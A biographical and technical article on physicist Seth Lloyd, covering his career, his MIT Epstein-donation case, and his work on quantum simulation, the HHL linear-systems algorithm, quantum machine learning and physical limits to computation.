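# Seth Lloyd: His Career, His Work on Quantum Computing and His Views on AI

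## Education, posts and honours

Seth Lloyd (born 1960) is an American physicist and a professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He studies how atoms, electrons and light store and process information, and what a machine that uses their quantum behaviour could compute. He helped found the theory of quantum computing. Specialists know him best for a 1996 proof that a quantum computer could simulate a wide class of other quantum systems, and for a 2009 algorithm for linear equations. General readers are more likely to know his book *Programming the Universe* (2006), in which he argued that the universe is a quantum computer. In 2019 he published an essay on artificial intelligence.

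### From Harvard to Los Alamos

Lloyd received his bachelor's degree in physics from Harvard in 1982 and went to Cambridge on a Marshall Scholarship. There he completed Part III of the Mathematical Tripos, a one-year advanced course, in 1983 and an MPhil in the history and philosophy of science in 1984. He received his doctorate in 1988 from Rockefeller University in New York, where the physicist Heinz Pagels supervised him.

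*Seth Lloyd*, a short biography in Interalia Magazine, gives the dates of the two research fellowships he held next. From 1988 to 1991 he was at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he worked on applying ideas about information to quantum systems with Murray Gell-Mann, the Nobel laureate who had proposed the existence of quarks. From 1991 to 1994 he worked on quantum computation at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. He has also held an adjunct post since 1988 at the nearby Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. MIT hired him in 1994.

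### The thesis: how systems get and use information

Lloyd titled his thesis *Black Holes, Demons and the Loss of Coherence*. Its subject was how complex systems acquire information and how they use it, a question that is behind much of his later work. The demons come from James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment of 1867, in which a tiny being sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to extract useful work from a gas at uniform temperature without using any energy. Physicists eventually realized that the demon has to record what it learns about each molecule, and that erasing those records takes energy. On this view, information is a physical quantity, like energy and heat.

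One chapter, later made available separately as *Pure State Quantum Statistical Mechanics and Black Holes* (Lloyd, 1988), opens with a contrast between coins and electrons. Someone who flips a coin twenty times and gets nine heads can attribute the result to differences between the flips, such as the force of the thumb or the way the coin hit the ground. A physicist might instead prepare twenty electrons in exactly the same state, with their spins (a built-in magnetism) pointing along one axis, and measure each spin along an axis at right angles to the first. Nine may come out up and eleven down, although nothing distinguished the electrons beforehand.

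Quantum theory describes each of those electrons as being in a superposition of up and down. A superposition is a state that combines several alternatives, each with a number called its amplitude. The square of the amplitude's size is the probability that a measurement will find that alternative. Here both amplitudes have size 1/√2, so up and down each have probability one half. Measurement also changes the electron, so that once the physicist has found it up, it is in the up state and a second measurement along the same axis will find it up again.

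Lloyd's question was whether this built-in chance could do a job that physicists normally give to ignorance. The theory of heat treats a gas as if every microscopic state with the right energy were equally likely, and the usual excuse is that nobody knows which state the gas is really in. Lloyd showed that the excuse is largely unnecessary. Take a system with *n* independent quantum states available to it, pick one definite state at random from all their superpositions, and compute the average result of some measurement. It will typically differ from the textbook average by

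$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n+1}},$$

where σ is the spread of results that the textbook method predicts. The number *n* grows so fast with the size of the system that the difference soon vanishes. Twenty spins already have 2²⁰, or about a million, independent states. If up counts as +1 and down as −1, the textbook average for any one spin is 0, and a randomly chosen state of all twenty will typically miss it by about 0.001. For a litre of gas no instrument could detect the discrepancy.

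The result holds for most states and most measurements, but any experimenter can arrange exceptions. Electrons prepared pointing up will all come out up when measured along that axis. Such states are rare among all possible states, however, and Lloyd concluded that large quantum systems look random, even to an observer who knows their state completely, chiefly because quantum mechanics is statistical.

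### Thermodynamic depth

In the year Lloyd received his doctorate, he and Pagels also published a proposal for measuring complexity. Entropy, the standard measure of disorder, is a poor measure of complexity. It is highest for a gas, whose molecules could be anywhere, and very low for a perfect crystal, yet neither seems complex in the way a living cell does. Lloyd and Pagels also wanted a measure that matched their starting intuition, described in *Measuring complexity* (2019), that a complex thing together with its copy is not much more complex than the thing alone.

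Their answer was to look at how the object came about. Complexity should be a "measure of how hard it is to put something together", in a phrase that Crutchfield and Shalizi, in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, quote from the 1988 paper. To compute it, one first decides which large-scale states of the system to tell apart. One then lists the sequences of such states that could have led to the present one, *s*, and works out the probability *p* of each sequence given that the system did end up in *s*. The thermodynamic depth of *s* is the Shannon entropy of that list,

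$$D(s) = -\sum_{\text{histories}} p \,\log_2 p,$$

which is the number of bits of information needed, on average, to say which history actually happened. If only one history could have produced the object, its depth is zero. If eight were equally likely, its depth is three bits. Lloyd and Pagels argued that salt crystals, black holes and gases at a uniform temperature are all shallow, and that a cluster of proteins that assembles itself is deep.

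Rolf Landauer, the IBM physicist who had worked out the minimum energy needed to erase information, reviewed the idea in *Nature* that year. The review was favourable by his standards. *Complexity Measures*, an annotated bibliography, quotes him calling the idea one of the few efforts in the field that was "not conspicuously vacuous".

Later critics were harder on Lloyd and Pagels's measure, thermodynamic depth. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) compares a stone with a plant. The stone might be a petrified plant or might have formed in some other way, whereas a plant cannot be a "herbified stone". The stone therefore has more possible pasts, so the measure rates it as deeper than the plant. Tracing every object back to its original blueprint, which for a plant means the origin of life, could avoid this result, but Lloyd and Pagels did not specify how far back the histories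 should run.

James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi found a more basic fault in the first step, the choice of which states to tell apart. Investigators can get whatever depth they like by changing that choice. If they lump everything into one state, there is only one history, so the depth is zero. If they split one state into *n* equally likely versions that differ in nothing that matters, the depth rises by an amount proportional to log *n*. Crutchfield and Shalizi also proved that, as histories get longer, depth grows at the ordinary entropy rate of the process, a measure of its randomness. Their simplest example is a system that hops among three states at random, with equal odds every time. It has no structure, yet it gains log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of depth with each step.

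That undermines the definition, which was meant to give low values to mere randomness. Lloyd and Pagels got sensible results for crystals and proteins because they picked sensible states in each case. They discussed why some choices were better than others, but their definition contains no rule for choosing. *Measuring complexity* also concludes that Lloyd and Pagels meant to measure history but ended up measuring disorder.

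Lloyd collected rival measures instead of defending depth as the only candidate. He sorted them by whether they capture how hard a thing is to describe, how hard it is to make, or both. ISI Foundation's *Seth Lloyd*, a profile from the Italian research institute where he was a fellow, includes an invitation to email him others. The profile traces his work on quantum computers to the conviction behind his interest in these measures, that information processing and physics are closely linked.

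### The 1993 design for a quantum computer

At Los Alamos, Lloyd moved from theory to a design for a machine, published in *Science* as "A Potentially Realizable Quantum Computer" (1993). John Brockman, in his introduction to the 2019 essay collection *Possible Minds*, dates the design to Lloyd's time at Rockefeller. That is too early, since the paper came out five years after Lloyd left with his doctorate.

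By then the idea of a quantum computer was over a decade old. Paul Benioff, Richard Feynman and David Deutsch had shown during the 1980s that a quantum system could compute in principle, but their schemes relied on carefully tailored forces between the parts, and nobody knew of a material that supplied them. Lloyd instead asked what one could do with the weak forces that neighbouring atoms and molecules naturally exert on each other.

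His main example was a polymer, a long chain molecule, with three kinds of unit repeating in the order A, B, C. Each unit has a lowest-energy state, which stands for 0, and a long-lived excited state, which stands for 1. The unit is a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, and can be in 0, in 1 or in a superposition of the two. Arrays of nuclear spins or of quantum dots (specks of semiconductor that trap single electrons) would also work.

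Pulses of light or radio waves drive the machine. A pulse flips a unit between 0 and 1 only if its frequency matches the energy gap between the unit's two states. A, B and C units have different gaps, so a pulse can flip the B units without affecting the others. Forces between neighbouring units make logic operations possible by shifting each B's gap slightly, by an amount that depends on whether the A on its left and the C on its right are in 0 or 1. Each B therefore has four possible frequencies, one for each combination. A pulse at one of them flips only the B units that have, say, a 1 on the left and a 0 on the right.

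Conditional flips like these are enough to perform any computation. For example, to swap the contents of an A and the B next to it, the operator flips B if A is 1, then flips A if B is 1, then flips B again if A is 1. If A starts as 1 and B as 0, the first step makes both 1, the second changes A to 0, and the third changes nothing. Each step takes two pulses because the flipped unit's other neighbour may be in either state, so a swap takes six. Swaps also let the operator load data. The unit at the end of the chain has only one neighbour and therefore its own frequency, so the operator can write a bit there, move it inward by swapping, and write the next.

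So far this is an ordinary computer on a very small scale. It becomes a quantum computer when the operator changes the length of a pulse. A pulse half as long as the one that flips a unit will put a unit that began in 0 into a superposition of 0 and 1 with amplitudes of equal size. Suppose the operator does this to an A and then applies the rule "flip B if A is 1" to a neighbouring B that is in 0. The pair is now in a superposition of "both 0" and "both 1". The pair has a definite state but neither unit has one of its own, which physicists call entanglement. Measuring A gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and measuring B then always gives the same result.

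Measurement also makes quantum computers awkward to use. A chain of 50 qubits can be in a superposition of all 2⁵⁰ strings of 0s and 1s, roughly a million billion, but measuring it gives just one string. A useful algorithm has to arrange the amplitudes so that this string is likely to be informative.

Lloyd argued that the design was feasible because its requirements were modest. The chain needs no wires, and nobody has to aim a beam at a single atom, because the frequency of a pulse determines which atoms respond. Chemists and physicists had used trains of precisely timed pulses on nuclear spins for decades. The design's weak point was error. Disturbances from the surroundings destroy superpositions, and the correction method in the 1993 paper, which lets faulty units shed energy to their surroundings, protected only ordinary 0s and 1s. A chain under constant correction therefore worked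 as a conventional parallel computer. To exploit superposition, a chain had to finish computing before disturbances destroyed the superpositions. In 1995 Peter Shor published the first code that protects superpositions.

Lloyd's credit for the design depends on the word "feasible". MIT's *Seth Lloyd*, his curriculum vitae, describes him as the first to propose a technologically feasible design for a quantum computer. In 2015 MIT News' *Seth Lloyd, leading quantum mechanics expert, appointed Nam P. Suh Professor* credited him with the first "realizable" design. Both statements come from Lloyd or his employer, and neither is a claim that he invented the quantum computer, which would be false. It is easier to defend the claim that he moved the subject from imaginary forces to real ones, and the pulse method was later used in the laboratory. In 1998 Isaac Chuang, Lloyd and three colleagues used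 radio pulses to run a small quantum algorithm on two nuclear spins in chloroform molecules. MIT credits his collaborations with the first experimental demonstrations of quantum algorithms, though Jonathan Jones and Michele Mosca at Oxford reported a similar experiment the same year.

### MIT posts and honours

Lloyd joined MIT as an assistant professor in December 1994, received tenure in 2001 and became a full professor in June 2002. He works in the mechanical engineering department, which is unusual for a theorist of quantum information, and he jokes about this by calling himself a "quantum mechanic", according to Closer to Truth's *Seth Lloyd*. He is there partly because of Nam P. Suh, who ran the department from 1991 to 2001 and, in the words of a later head, Gang Chen, brought "quantum mechanical engineering" into it. In 2015 Lloyd became the first holder of a chair that a former student,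 Hock Tan, had endowed in Suh's name. He has also directed MIT's W. M. Keck Center for Extreme Quantum Information Theory.

His early awards include Harvard's Sargent Prize (1981) and a Lindbergh Fellowship (1994). According to his department's web profile at MIT, *Seth Lloyd*, he won MIT's Edgerton Prize in 2001, was elected a Fellow of the American Physical Society in 2007, and won the international prize for quantum communication, measurement and computation in 2012. He has also won MIT's Alan J. Lazarus Award for advising first-year students.

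Some biographies also call Lloyd a professor of physics. That was a secondary appointment, and The Tech's *Physics department suspends Seth Lloyd's secondary appointment* reported in February 2020 that the head of physics, Peter Fisher, had suspended it. MIT's final decision on Lloyd's case, ten months later, did not mention the appointment.

### The Epstein donations

The case concerned research money from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution. In *I am writing to apologize to Jeffrey Epstein's victims* (August 2019), Lloyd described accepting grants in 2012 and 2017 as "professional as well as moral failings".

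MIT hired outside lawyers to investigate. In *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, Braceras, Chunias and Martin (2020) put the two grants at $225,000 and also reported a personal gift of $60,000 from 2005 or 2006. They concluded that Lloyd had purposefully failed to tell MIT who was behind the 2012 money, and MIT put him on paid leave. Lloyd called the accusation "completely false" in a rebuttal quoted in The Tech's *Seth Lloyd denies he hid Epstein's identity from MIT* (2020), and wrote that he had sent the donation to MIT's officers precisely so that they could vet it.

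A panel of five senior professors then reviewed the evidence. The provost, Schmidt (2020), reported its findings that December in *Decision on Professor Seth Lloyd*. The panel did not find that Lloyd had tried to conceal the donor's name or get round MIT's vetting, and it cleared him of breaking any policy over the early gift and the 2017 grant. But a majority found that in 2012 he had violated the conflict-of-interest policy, and with it the policy on faculty misconduct, by not telling MIT about Epstein's conviction. The minority could not decide. MIT reinstated him, with training in professional conduct and five years of limits on his pay, fundraising and advising of first-year students.

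## Two quantum algorithms for simulating nature and solving linear equations

In 1993 Lloyd described how to build a quantum computer, but not what to use it for. By 1996 the best-known use was factoring large numbers, for which Peter Shor had found a fast quantum method in 1994. Lloyd took up the older idea that one quantum system could imitate another.

### Feynman's conjecture

The joint state of forty particles with spin has 2⁴⁰ amplitudes, about 10¹², one for each string of ups and downs. To calculate directly how the state changes, an ordinary computer needs a table of 2⁴⁰ rows and 2⁴⁰ columns, or about 10²⁴ entries. Each extra particle doubles the number of amplitudes and quadruples the table. Approximate methods can answer some questions about such systems, but they do not calculate the full evolution of an arbitrary state.

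In 1982 Richard Feynman proposed using forty controllable quantum systems to simulate the forty particles. He conjectured that a "universal quantum simulator" could be programmed to simulate any quantum system whose parts interact locally, but he gave only simple examples and no proof. Lloyd (1996) proved the conjecture in *Universal Quantum Simulators*.

Forty qubits can hold the state, but the simulation can still be slow. Building an arbitrary transformation of *N* qubits takes about 2²ᴺ operations, as many as an ordinary computer needs to calculate its effect. Lloyd avoided this problem by using the fact that real systems do not change arbitrarily. Each has a Hamiltonian, the mathematical object that gives its energy and determines how its quantum state changes over time. The Hamiltonian is usually a sum of terms that each involve only a few particles.

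### How the simulation works

Write the Hamiltonian as *H* = *H*₁ + … + *H*_L. The operation that carries the state forward by a time *t* is e^(−iHt). An experimenter usually cannot perform it in one go, but can perform the operation for any single term, since that involves only a few qubits. Lloyd's method is to apply *H*₁ for a short time *t*/*r*, then *H*₂ for the same time, and so on through the list, and then to repeat the whole cycle *r* times:

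$$e^{-iHt} \approx \left(e^{-iH_1t/r}\,e^{-iH_2t/r}\cdots e^{-iH_Lt/r}\right)^r.$$

He compared this to parallel parking. A car cannot move sideways, but a driver can shift it sideways by going forward and back many times.

The formula is only approximate because the order of operations matters in quantum mechanics. For two terms, the difference between the two orders is the commutator, [*H*ᵢ, *H*ⱼ] = *H*ᵢ*H*ⱼ − *H*ⱼ*H*ᵢ. The main part of the error is at most

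$$\frac{t^2}{2r}\sum_{i>j}\big\|[H_i,H_j]\big\|,$$

where the bars denote the size of an operator. More slices mean less error, and to keep the error below ε, *r* has to grow in proportion to *t*²/ε. Each slice gets shorter as their number rises, so the total time for which the forces act still grows only in proportion to *t*.

A single qubit with *H* = *X* + *Z* illustrates this. *X* swaps 0 and 1, while *Z* leaves 0 alone and reverses the sign of the amplitude of 1. Their commutator has size 2. *A Theory of Trotter Error* (Childs, Su and colleagues, 2019) proves that the error in one slice is at most half the square of the slice's length times the size of the commutator. For a total time of 1, each slice has length 1/*r*, so its error is at most ½ × (1/*r*)² × 2 = 1/*r*². The total error over *r* slices is therefore at most 1/*r*, or 0.01 for 100 slices. The actual error for 100 slices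 is about 0.007, because the errors of different slices partly cancel.

### What the proof covers, and later methods

Lloyd's proof applies whenever each term of the Hamiltonian acts on at most a fixed number of particles and the number of terms grows no faster than a power of the system's size. The particles in a term need not be neighbours, and the terms may change with time. He extended the argument to systems in contact with their surroundings, provided this contact is also local, and suggested that noise in the computer could simulate noise in the system under study. He later used the theorem to argue that the universe computes.

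Some questions about a quantum system can remain hard despite the proof, because preparing the starting state or measuring something informative at the end can itself be a hard computation. Lloyd compared his method with direct classical simulation and did not prove that ordinary computers must fail at the task. Nobody has ruled out a more efficient classical method, though most experts doubt that one exists.

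He also wrote, optimistically, that a few tens or hundreds of operations would be enough for a system like the forty spins. Forty spins in a line have 39 neighbouring pairs, so even 100 slices require 3,900 operations on pairs. The number of rounds falls to a few hundred only if the machine can act on many pairs at once, which Lloyd proposed.

The journal received Lloyd's paper in February 1996, and in March Zalka (1996) and Wiesner (1996), in *Simulations of Many-Body Quantum Systems by a Quantum Computer*, posted related proposals. Childs and colleagues credit Lloyd with the first explicit algorithm for Hamiltonians of this kind. They also point out that he kept only the leading part of the error when estimating how many slices a simulation needs. For some systems, including lattices with forces between neighbours, the remaining parts can be larger at a fixed slice length. This did not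 cast doubt on his basic conclusion that enough slices give any desired accuracy, and Berry, Ahokas, Cleve and Sanders later supplied a rigorous bound for the full error.

Later methods need fewer gates (basic operations). Higher-order formulas arrange the slices so that the leading errors cancel. Quantum signal processing builds the whole evolution without slicing, from repeated calls to a circuit that encodes *H*. A method called qDRIFT picks terms at random, choosing the strong ones more often, so its gate count does not depend on the number of terms. Zlokapa, Allen and Harrow (2026), in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Hamiltonian Simulation*, compare the number of gates each method needs, leaving out constant factors and scaling time so that the strengths of the terms add up to 1.

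| Method | Gates for *L* terms, time *t*, error ε |
|---|---|
| First-order slices, as in Lloyd's method | *L* *t*²/ε |
| Higher-order formulas | slightly more than *L* *t* |
| Quantum signal processing | *L* × (*t* + log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε)) |
| Random sampling (qDRIFT) | *t*²/ε |

Zlokapa and colleagues proved that a hybrid method, which uses slices for the strong terms and random sampling for the weak ones, is essentially the best possible unless a method exploits further structure in the system. They also note that the history of the subject is "littered with claims of optimality or near-optimality, followed by further improvements". Slicing has survived because many real systems have structure it can exploit. Childs and colleagues showed that earlier error bounds could be several orders of magnitude too pessimistic, and that slicing beats newer methods for many systems. *Multivariate Quantum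 Signal Processing* (2026) notes that formulas of Lloyd's type make more direct use of short-range forces.

### The HHL algorithm

Lloyd's other well-known algorithm uses simulation as a component to solve a problem from outside physics. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008) described the method, now called HHL after their initials, in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, which appeared in a journal in 2009. The equations have the form *A***x** = **b**, where *A* is an *N* × *N* matrix (a square table of numbers), **b** is a known list of *N* numbers and **x** is the unknown list. HHL prepares a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of **x**. Forty qubits can hold about 10¹² entries.

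The steps are easiest to follow in a case small enough to solve by hand:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf b=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf x=\begin{pmatrix}3/4\\-1/4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The method relies on eigenvectors, the vectors that *A* stretches without turning. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue, λ. Here *A* stretches (1, 1) by 2 and (1, −1) by 1, and **b** is ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1). Dividing each part by its eigenvalue gives the solution, ¼(1, 1) + ½(1, −1) = (3/4, −1/4). HHL does the same division for matrices so large that nobody could list their eigenvectors.

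The algorithm begins with phase estimation. The computer loads **b** as a quantum state, treats *A* as a Hamiltonian, and simulates it for a superposition of different lengths of time. The simulation changes only an eigenvector's phase, an angle attached to its amplitude, which turns at a rate set by the eigenvalue. The quantum Fourier transform then records this rate in a separate set of qubits. In the example, the result is an equal superposition of (1, 1) labelled "2" and (1, −1) labelled "1".

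The computer then divides by the eigenvalue λ by rotating an extra qubit, the flag, so that its amplitude for 1 is *C*/λ. The constant *C* must be no larger than the smallest eigenvalue, because no amplitude can exceed 1 in size. With *C* = 1, the flag's amplitude for 1 is ½ for the label "2" and 1 for the label "1".

The computer then runs phase estimation backwards to erase the labels. Without this step, the two parts of the state could not interfere with each other, and a final measurement in the example would give 0 and 1 equally often instead of reflecting the solution.

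Last, the operator measures the flag. It comes up 1 with probability ½ × (½)² + ½ × 1² = 5/8. If it comes up 0, the run has failed and must start again. After a success, the remaining qubit is in the state (3/√10, −1/√10), which is **x** scaled to length 1. Measuring that qubit gives 0 with probability 9/10 and 1 with probability 1/10. From repeated runs, the operator can therefore learn that one unknown is three times the size of the other, but needs another kind of measurement to find that their signs differ.

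### Speed and conditions

Harrow and colleagues put the running time at roughly log(*N*) *s*²κ²/ε, where *s* is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row and ε is the error. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue in absolute value, and is 2 in the example. They compared their algorithm with the classical conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess by repeatedly multiplying by *A*. That method takes about *N* *s* √κ log(1/ε) steps when all the eigenvalues are positive.

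Suppose *s* = 10, κ = 100 and ε = 0.01. For 10¹² unknowns, these formulas give about 5 × 10¹⁴ steps for conjugate gradient and 4 × 10⁹ for HHL. For a million unknowns, they give about 5 × 10⁸ steps for conjugate gradient and 2 × 10⁹ for HHL, so the classical method needs fewer. The formulas omit constant factors, and a step on a quantum computer is likely to be far slower than one on an ordinary chip, so HHL would become faster only at a larger number of unknowns than the formulas give.

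The advantage also depends on conditions that many practical problems do not meet:

- **b** must be quick to load. If it is a list of *N* unrelated numbers in ordinary memory, just reading it takes *N* steps. Loading is fast when a formula gives the entries and their partial sums, or when another quantum routine produces the state.
- The matrix must be easy to simulate, which in the basic version means that it is sparse (few nonzero entries per row) and that the computer can find those entries quickly.
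- The condition number must be small. An exponential gain requires κ and 1/ε to grow no faster than a power of log *N*.
- The user must want only a summary of **x**. Reading out every entry takes at least *N* runs, which cancels the gain.

*New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives an example of a useful summary. If every unknown is 1 or −1, the user can estimate from the output state what fraction of them are −1 without finding out which ones.

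Within these limits, there is good reason to think the advantage is real. Harrow and colleagues showed how to rewrite any quantum computation of *T* steps as a sparse system of equations with a condition number proportional to *T*. An ordinary algorithm that matched HHL on all such systems could therefore simulate any quantum computer efficiently, which few computer scientists believe is possible.

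### Machine learning and dequantization

Much of machine learning consists of multiplying long lists of data by large matrices, so HHL gave reason to think that quantum computers might speed it up. Lloyd began working on this possibility with his postdocs around 2012. He, Masoud Mohseni and Patrick Rebentrost proposed quantum methods for assigning data to clusters, for principal component analysis and for support vector machines.

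Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which a data set varies most, which are eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the data. In the quantum version, the computer loads the data into a quantum state and applies phase estimation, which returns an eigenvector at random. The more the data varies along an eigenvector, the more likely it is to be returned. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates two classes of examples by the widest margin. Lloyd and his colleagues used a variant in which finding the boundary means solving a system of linear equations, and they solved it with an approach like that of HHL.

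Lloyd and his coauthors claimed exponential speedups for clustering and principal component analysis. Ewin Tang (2018) showed in *Quantum-inspired classical algorithms for principal component analysis and supervised clustering* that these claims depended on an unequal comparison between quantum and classical algorithms. The quantum methods assume that a computer can quickly load a list of data **x** as a quantum state. Measuring that state picks out entry *i* with probability proportional to *x*ᵢ², so Tang argued that a classical competitor should be allowed to sample entries with the same probabilities.

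Such samples can be used to estimate the sum of the products of two vectors' entries. For example, if **x** = (3, 4) and **y** = (1, 2), the sum is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. Each draw selects entry 1 with probability 9/25 or entry 2 with probability 16/25, and the value recorded is *y*ᵢ × 25/*x*ᵢ, where 25 is the squared length of **x**. This value is 8.33 or 12.5, and its average, weighted by those probabilities, is exactly 11. The number of draws needed for a given accuracy, relative to the lengths of the two vectors, does not depend on how many entries they have. For clustering, this technique alone reduced the quantum advantage from exponential to quadratic.

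To find principal components, Tang sampled rows and then columns of the data matrix and analysed the much smaller matrix that resulted. This works when the original matrix is close to low rank, meaning a few directions account for nearly all the data. Finding an ordinary algorithm that nearly matches a quantum one, when both have comparable access to the data, is now called dequantization. *Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (2019) extended this approach to support vector machines and the inversion of low-rank matrices. Lloyd contributed to this work himself, co-writing a 2018 paper on low-rank inversion with Tang and András Gilyén.

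None of this dequantizes HHL for sparse matrices. The running time of Tang's method rises steeply with a quantity *K*, the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries divided by the square of the smallest stretching factor that matters. *K* is modest for low-rank data. In the sparse systems that suit HHL, all *N* eigenvalues matter and none is very small compared with the others, so *K* is at least *N* and the classical method is far too slow.

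Even on low-rank data, Tang's early algorithms were far from practical. *Quantum-Inspired Machine Learning* (2023) describes how later work cut their dependence on the overall size of the data matrix from the 36th power to the sixth. Quantum computers may also keep an exponential advantage on data from quantum experiments. According to *Covariance matrix preparation for quantum principal component analysis* (2022), researchers at Caltech and Google argued in 2021 that Tang's sampling assumption gives classical algorithms too much power in that setting, though her result stands for ordinary data.

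A year after Tang's paper, Lloyd (2019) was still enthusiastic in *Communal Intelligence*, a talk published that October. He said that with Google's 50-qubit machine "you could in principle diagonalize a 10¹² by 10¹² matrix", which would ordinarily take "Avogadro's number of operations" (about 6 × 10²³). The size is right, since 40 qubits can hold a vector with 10¹² entries and the other ten could record an eigenvalue. But diagonalizing a matrix normally means finding all its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and each run would yield only one approximate eigenvalue and a quantum state that could not be read out efficiently. The machine would also have to load or simulate the matrix quickly, and Tang had already removed the exponential advantage for low-rank classical data. Noise also limited the machines of 2019, which Lloyd called "piddling and tiny" in the same talk, to short computations.

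### Linear-system algorithms in 2026

Theorists have greatly improved on the original HHL. They usually compare algorithms by counting queries, the number of times an algorithm looks up entries of *A*. For HHL, this number grows as κ²/ε. Andris Ambainis reduced the dependence on κ from quadratic to nearly linear. Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence*, then replaced the factor 1/ε with a power of log(1/ε). This second improvement applies to preparing the state accurately, but estimating a number from the state by repeated measurement still takes more runs as the required precision rises.

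In September 2026, Bravo-Prieto, Harrow and Kothari (2026) settled the question for sparse matrices in *An Optimal Quantum Linear Systems Algorithm*. Their algorithm's query count grows as κ√*s* log(1/ε), and they proved that no quantum algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. With *s* = 10, κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 1,500, compared with a million for HHL's κ²/ε before counting its dependence on *s*. Their main step was to replace the equations with a larger system that has about *N*² unknowns. This would be far more work for an ordinary computer, but it only about doubles the number of qubits needed to hold the unknowns. ChatGPT helped develop the proof that the algorithm works.

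Loading **b** can also take a lot of computation, and Gao, Ji and Liu (2026) counted it separately in *Simultaneously Query-Optimal Quantum Linear-System Algorithm*. Their algorithm uses both *A* and **b** as few times as possible, up to constant factors. It loads **b** only while producing a rough answer and then refines that answer using *A* alone, so greater precision does not require loading **b** more times.

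These theorems count queries, not the running time of a real machine. A single query may take many gates, and error correction multiplies the resources needed again. Zlokapa and colleagues found that for Hamiltonian simulation, query counts can leave out a factor as large as the number of terms in the Hamiltonian. Gao and colleagues cite work by Costa, An, Babbush and Berry that begins to estimate the practical requirements, with numerical tests of a leading solver from 2022. The first laboratory tests of HHL were tiny. *Experimental realization of quantum algorithm for solving linear systems of equations* (2013) used two qubits to record the eigenvalues, enough for a problem the size of the worked example.

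## The universe as a computer

Lloyd's 1996 theorem concerned what quantum computers can simulate. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), he asked how much computing any piece of matter could do with any technology. His example was a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". He then counted the operations of the whole universe, and later argued that the universe is a computer.

### Energy limits speed

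An elementary operation is one step of information processing, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1. The flip counts only if a measurement can distinguish the new state from the old one with certainty. Margolus and Levitin had proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a quantum system takes at least πħ/(2*E*) to make such a change, where *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

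A single qubit shows where the formula comes from. Let 0 be an equal superposition of a state with energy zero and a state with energy 2*E*, so that the average energy is *E*. Let 1 be the same superposition with the sign of the second amplitude reversed. An amplitude's phase turns at a rate equal to the energy divided by ħ, so in time *t* the first amplitude stays still while the second turns through an angle of 2*Et*/ħ. The sign has reversed when this angle reaches π, at *t* = πħ/(2*E*).

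A system can therefore make at most

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

such changes per second, and Lloyd took this as the limit on its operations. Sharing the energy among more logic gates does not help, because a thousand gates with a thousandth of the energy each run a thousand times more slowly. For one kilogram, *E* = *mc*² is 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules. Doubling that and dividing by πħ gives about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

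Real computers fall far short of this, since almost all their energy stays in the mass of their particles. Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each nucleus might perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Quantum computers made of nuclear spins flip bits as fast as the formula allows, but only if *E* is taken to be the tiny energy of the interaction between a spin and the magnetic field that drives it.

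The step from changes of state to operations can be challenged. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) described systems whose computing speed, relative to their energy, grows without limit as the computation gets longer. The Margolus–Levitin theorem still holds for these systems, but it does not cap the number of computing steps. Jordan argued that a cap requires further assumptions, such as how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. Some physicists still use Lloyd's formula as a general limit, as in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025).

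### Entropy limits memory

A system with *W* distinguishable states can store log₂ *W* bits. Entropy, *S*, is Boltzmann's constant *k* times the natural logarithm of *W*, so the maximum memory is *S*/(*k* ln 2) bits. To estimate the maximum entropy of a kilogram of matter confined to a litre, Lloyd treated all of it as radiation. This gives a temperature of about 590 million degrees and a memory of 2 × 10³¹ bits.

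Lloyd did not expect anyone to build this machine, whose memory would look like "a thermonuclear explosion". It would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Even with one error in ten billion operations, that would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He assumed complete control over the machine's state to find the limits, but wrote that this was "certainly not possible in current practice".

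### The capacity of the universe

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd applied both limits to everything within the horizon, the region from which light has had time to reach us. Its volume is roughly (*ct*)³, where *t* is the age of the universe. Multiplying by the density of matter, ρ, and by *c*² gives the energy. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by *t* gives the total so far:

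$$\frac{\rho c^2\,(ct)^3}{\hbar}\times t=\frac{\rho c^5t^4}{\hbar}.$$

With a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10¹⁰ years, this comes to about 2 × 10¹¹⁹. Lloyd also assumed that the universe is near its critical density, at which gravity only just fails to halt the expansion. The density is then about 1/*Gt*², where *G* is the gravitational constant, and the total becomes (*t*/*t*_P)². Here *t*_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the scale at which gravity and quantum effects matter equally, and the result is 3 × 10¹²¹. Lloyd ignored factors such as 2π throughout and gave a round figure of 10¹²⁰, which lies between the two results.

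To estimate the universe's memory capacity, Lloyd imagined converting all its matter into radiation. The number of bits is then roughly the number of operations raised to the power ¾, or 10⁹⁰. If gravity can also store information, the limit rises to 10¹²⁰ bits. This figure relies on the holographic principle, a conjecture that the area of a region's boundary limits the information inside it. Lloyd also assumed that matter was the main form of energy for most of cosmic history. Including dark energy would change the totals by less than his rounding did.

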